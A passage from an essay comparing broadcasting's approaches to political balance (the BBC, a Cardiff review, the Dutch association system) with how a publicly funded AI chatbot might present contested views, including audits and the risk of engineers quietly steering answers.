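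The developer could copy the Cardiff review too. Every year, independent researchers could ask the model the same few hundred contested questions and publish which positions it presented, and in what order. The BBC changed its written policy but not its journalists' habits. A developer would have an advantage here because, after changing its policy, it could retrain the model and test whether the answers had changed.

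The Dutch system suggests a way to combine both kinds of pluralism. The state could pay for one base model, as it pays for shared channels, and give any association with enough members the computing time to post-train its own version. People who wanted several views in one answer could use a common version. The associations would still need engineers, and small groups might struggle to recruit enough members.

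Other features of broadcasting have no close counterpart in chatbots. The BBC can balance its output over weeks, but someone may ask a chatbot about assisted dying only once. Everyone can also watch the same bulletin and complain about it, while chatbot conversations are private and the answers vary with the wording of the question, so a user who complains about a slanted answer may be unable to reproduce it.

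The most important difference may be that a public model has no newsroom. A government that wants to control a broadcaster needs the cooperation of many journalists, who can refuse, resign or sue, as the Moldovan journalists did. Journalists also belong to a profession with its own standards, and could find work elsewhere if the news market is large. A few engineers could change how a public model answers every political question, and users might not notice for months.
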